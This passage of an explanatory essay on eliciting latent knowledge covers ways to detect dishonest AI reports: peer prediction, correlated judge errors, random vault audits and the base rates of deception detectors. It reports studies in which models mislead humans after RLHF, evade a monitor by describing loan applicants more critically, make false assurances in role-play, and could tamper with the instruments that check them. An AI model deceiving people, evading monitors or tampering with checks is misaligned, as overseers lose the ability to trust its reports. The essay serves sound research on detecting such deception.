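where P is the expert's probability. If the expert gave the other answer a probability of 10% beforehand and 40% afterwards, the score is log 4, or about 1.39. Qiu and colleagues prove that honest answers form an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium has a higher expected payoff, if all the models start from the same probabilities. With a large and varied enough group, honesty is still approximately an equilibrium when those probabilities differ.

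Researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer-prediction score. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert model used for scoring had only 135 million parameters. Asking a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly worked less well.

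Peer prediction got better at detecting deception as the answering models grew larger relative to the expert. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert relies more on the answer it receives because it can't work out the answer itself, so a misleading answer does more damage. The trend also appeared with the model from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, which had learned to mislead people from ordinary human feedback rather than from a prompt.

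The scores are much less reliable for judging a single answer. Depending on the pairing of experts and answering model, the honest version of a model outscored its deceptive version on 44% to 81% of questions. The correlation between average score and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics but −0.56 in general knowledge.

The results also depend on how many of the answering models are deceptive. With four answering models and a 7-billion-parameter expert, honest answers scored higher when one model was deceptive, but deceptive answers scored higher when two or three were. With a smaller expert, honest answers still scored higher when two models were deceptive, but results were mixed when three were. Qiu and colleagues say that their theorems don't cover models that collude.

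Human simulators don't need to collude to score well. They all copy the same viewer, so when one says the diamond is "in the room", the others' answers become easier to predict. An honest reporter can still score well if it gives a full account, because "a robber put up a screen that shows the diamond" also helps the expert predict that the others will say "in the room". An honest reporter that can only answer yes or no can't pass on that information.

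Goel applied the idea of surprisingly common answers to a single language model. He scored each possible answer by

P(answer | question) / P(answer | "?")

where the denominator is how likely the answer is after a bare question mark. When asked which Dutch city has the headquarters of the government, a model may lean towards Amsterdam because people write about it so often. Dividing by the general probability of each answer helps The Hague. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions about popular misconceptions, accuracy rose by up to 24 percentage points.

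But a surprisingly likely answer can still be very improbable. Suppose the AI gives "gone" a probability of 2% tonight and 1% on a typical night. The ratio of tonight's probability to the typical one is 2 for "gone" and 98/99 for "in the room", so the method would report a theft even though the AI gives "in the room" a probability of 98%. Goel also notes that the theory for crowds doesn't carry over directly, because a language model isn't a group of people who each make independent observations.

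### Nine judges, two votes

Ten copies of the same model can't provide independent reports because they have the same weights. If one has learned to report what a viewer would conclude, they all have. Random sampling may change their wording, but it doesn't give any of them separate evidence about the vault.

Different models are only partly independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one followed from the other. The correct label was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. To measure how much the models' mistakes overlapped, Kohli used

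effective number of votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, this gives 2.18. Ten identical copies, with φ = 1, would count as one vote.

On the 319 items where all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Nine independent judges of similar accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements, since Kohli deliberately included sentences that people had labelled differently. But models share mistakes on other tasks too. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of the 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was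 right on 98.4%.

This may get worse as models improve, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

### When two methods agree

An owner could instead combine different kinds of evidence, such as the AI's answer and a probe on its activations. Suppose each is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, both are right 81% of the time and both are wrong 1% of the time. They agree on 82% of questions, and when they agree they are right 0.81 / 0.82 = 98.8% of the time. If they share all their errors, agreement adds nothing:

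| Correlation between errors | How often they agree | How often they are right when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 98.8% |
| 0.39, the average among Kohli's judges | 89% | 94.9% |
| 1 | 100% | 90% |

Too much agreement between methods is a warning sign. If two methods are each right 90% of the time but agree on 95% of questions, they must both be wrong on 7.5% of them. The owner can calculate this without knowing which answers are wrong, but only if the 90% figures hold for the questions she is asking.

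These averages can also hide the cases that matter most. On ordinary nights, a human simulator and a probe trained on viewers' labels may make independent mistakes, as when a shadow causes the probe to err or the simulator misinterprets a question. On a night with a perfect fake screen, both may output "in the room" because both track what a viewer would believe. To make agreement informative on such a night, the owner needs a method whose errors don't depend on what people can see, such as changing the AI's representation of the diamond and checking whether its prediction for the scale changes.

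Perez and Long similarly recommend comparing self-reports with signs of the reported state inside the model. If a model reports that it is thinking about a dog and its activations contain a representation of a dog, the two support each other. They expect these comparisons to be more useful at first for discrediting reports than for confirming them, for instance by showing that a model is imitating science fiction.

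### Opening some of the vaults

Sometimes a person can find out the truth, but only slowly or at great expense. The owner of 1,000 vaults might be able to open only 50. If she picks those 50 at random after the AI has reported on all 1,000, and scores only those reports, the AI still minimises its expected penalty by being honest about every vault. A reporter that gave the answer a viewer would reach from the screen would be penalised whenever she opened a vault whose screen showed a convincing fake. Of the substitutes considered here, this gives the most direct evidence against a human simulator, because the score no longer depends on what a viewer concludes.

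Rare thefts are easy to miss, though. If 10 of the 1,000 vaults have lost their diamonds without any visible sign, she has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of missing all 10 when she opens 50 vaults. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, she would have to open about a quarter of the vaults.

To save effort, she could let another AI judge most of the reports and use the opened vaults to correct its errors. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that if the judge is no more capable than the model it judges, no method of correction can reduce the number of true answers she needs by more than half.

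Opening the vault is a useful check only if it shows people what is really inside. Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* considers tampering that no later experiment would expose. The AI might have irreparably compromised the instruments that record the experiment. It might also propose one experiment while the person sees something quite different. One possible defence is to use the same sensors and controls that the AI depends on, so that tampering with them would also hinder the AI. A check that comes too late may improve the AI's future reports, but it won't bring back the diamond.

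### Was the false report dishonest?

Suppose the owner opens a vault, finds it empty, and sees that the AI had reported the diamond safe. The AI may have lied or made a mistake. To test any method for detecting dishonesty, researchers need confidently labelled examples of both. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers don't yet have such examples.

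Smith and colleagues focus mainly on strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to achieve something, as a poker player does by bluffing. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play in the garden may be deceiving its owner in this way, or it may simply have learned that whining gets the door opened. One could test this by watching what the dog does when its owner is plainly sceptical.

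Other researchers trained a model to assess loan applications. They rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. Here too, it is unclear whether the model planned to fool the monitor or just acquired a habit.

ELK can partly avoid this problem, because the best-guess definition of honesty doesn't depend on intent. But the researcher still has to know the best guess, and two other problems make that hard.

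Role-play can make it hard to tell whether a model is lying. Smith and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a prompt from the MASK benchmark in which it guards secret documents and must hide a breach from the President. The model assured him that everything was secure, but it also described its own posture and steady voice, as if it were writing a story. When the researchers asked it who would be most likely to send such prompts, it often named an AI safety researcher. MASK would count the assurance to the President as a lie, though the model may not have been trying to deceive anyone.

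A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. Asking it to pretend to be Qwen didn't have this effect. Gemini's false claim to be Qwen may therefore have been sincere.

To get around these problems, Smith and colleagues considered labelling a reply as deceptive when the model's written reasoning states an intention to deceive. This works for current models, but a detector tested only on such examples may have learned to recognise words about deceiving people, and might miss a model that never wrote its intention down. They also considered fine-tuning a known belief into a model, but researchers would still have to check that the model holds the belief, which is the circularity that *Did you lie?* pointed out.

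Smith and colleagues see more promise in studying models that act as well as talk. If we know what someone wants and what they do, we can often infer what they believe. If the vault's AI said the diamond was safe while sending guards after a van, its actions would be evidence against its words. But this inference requires knowing the AI's goal, and they consider language models' goals much less certain than animals'.

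Wrong labels can make a detector look better than it is. Suppose half of the "lies" in a test are really role-play. If the detector flags all of the role-play but only 60% of the real lies, it will appear to catch 80% of lies.

### Rare lies and false alarms

Even a detector with accurately measured error rates can be wrong in most of its alarms. Suppose 1% of an AI's reports are dishonest, and a detector catches 80% of those but also flags 5% of honest reports. For 10,000 reports, the results would be:

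| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonest | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Honest | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

Of the 575 alarms, 80 are correct, or about 14%. If the detector catches only 60% of lies, as in the example with role-play, the share of correct alarms falls to about 11%. For half of the alarms to be correct, a detector that catches 80% of lies could flag no more than about 0.8% of honest reports.

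A second detector with the same error rates would help if its mistakes were independent of the first's. Both would flag 64 of the dishonest reports and about 25 of the honest ones, so 72% of the reports flagged by both would be dishonest. However, counting only those reports would miss 36 dishonest ones instead of 20. If the two detectors made exactly the same mistakes, the share of flagged reports that were dishonest would stay at 14%.

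An alarm that is usually wrong can still help the owner decide where to look. Suppose each of the 10,000 reports says that a different vault is safe, and every dishonest one conceals a theft. If she opened the 575 vaults whose reports set off the alarm, she would find 80 thefts, compared with about 6 if she opened 575 vaults at random. But she should also open some of the other vaults at random, because 20 dishonest reports set off no alarm, and those may include the thefts that people are least able to recognise.
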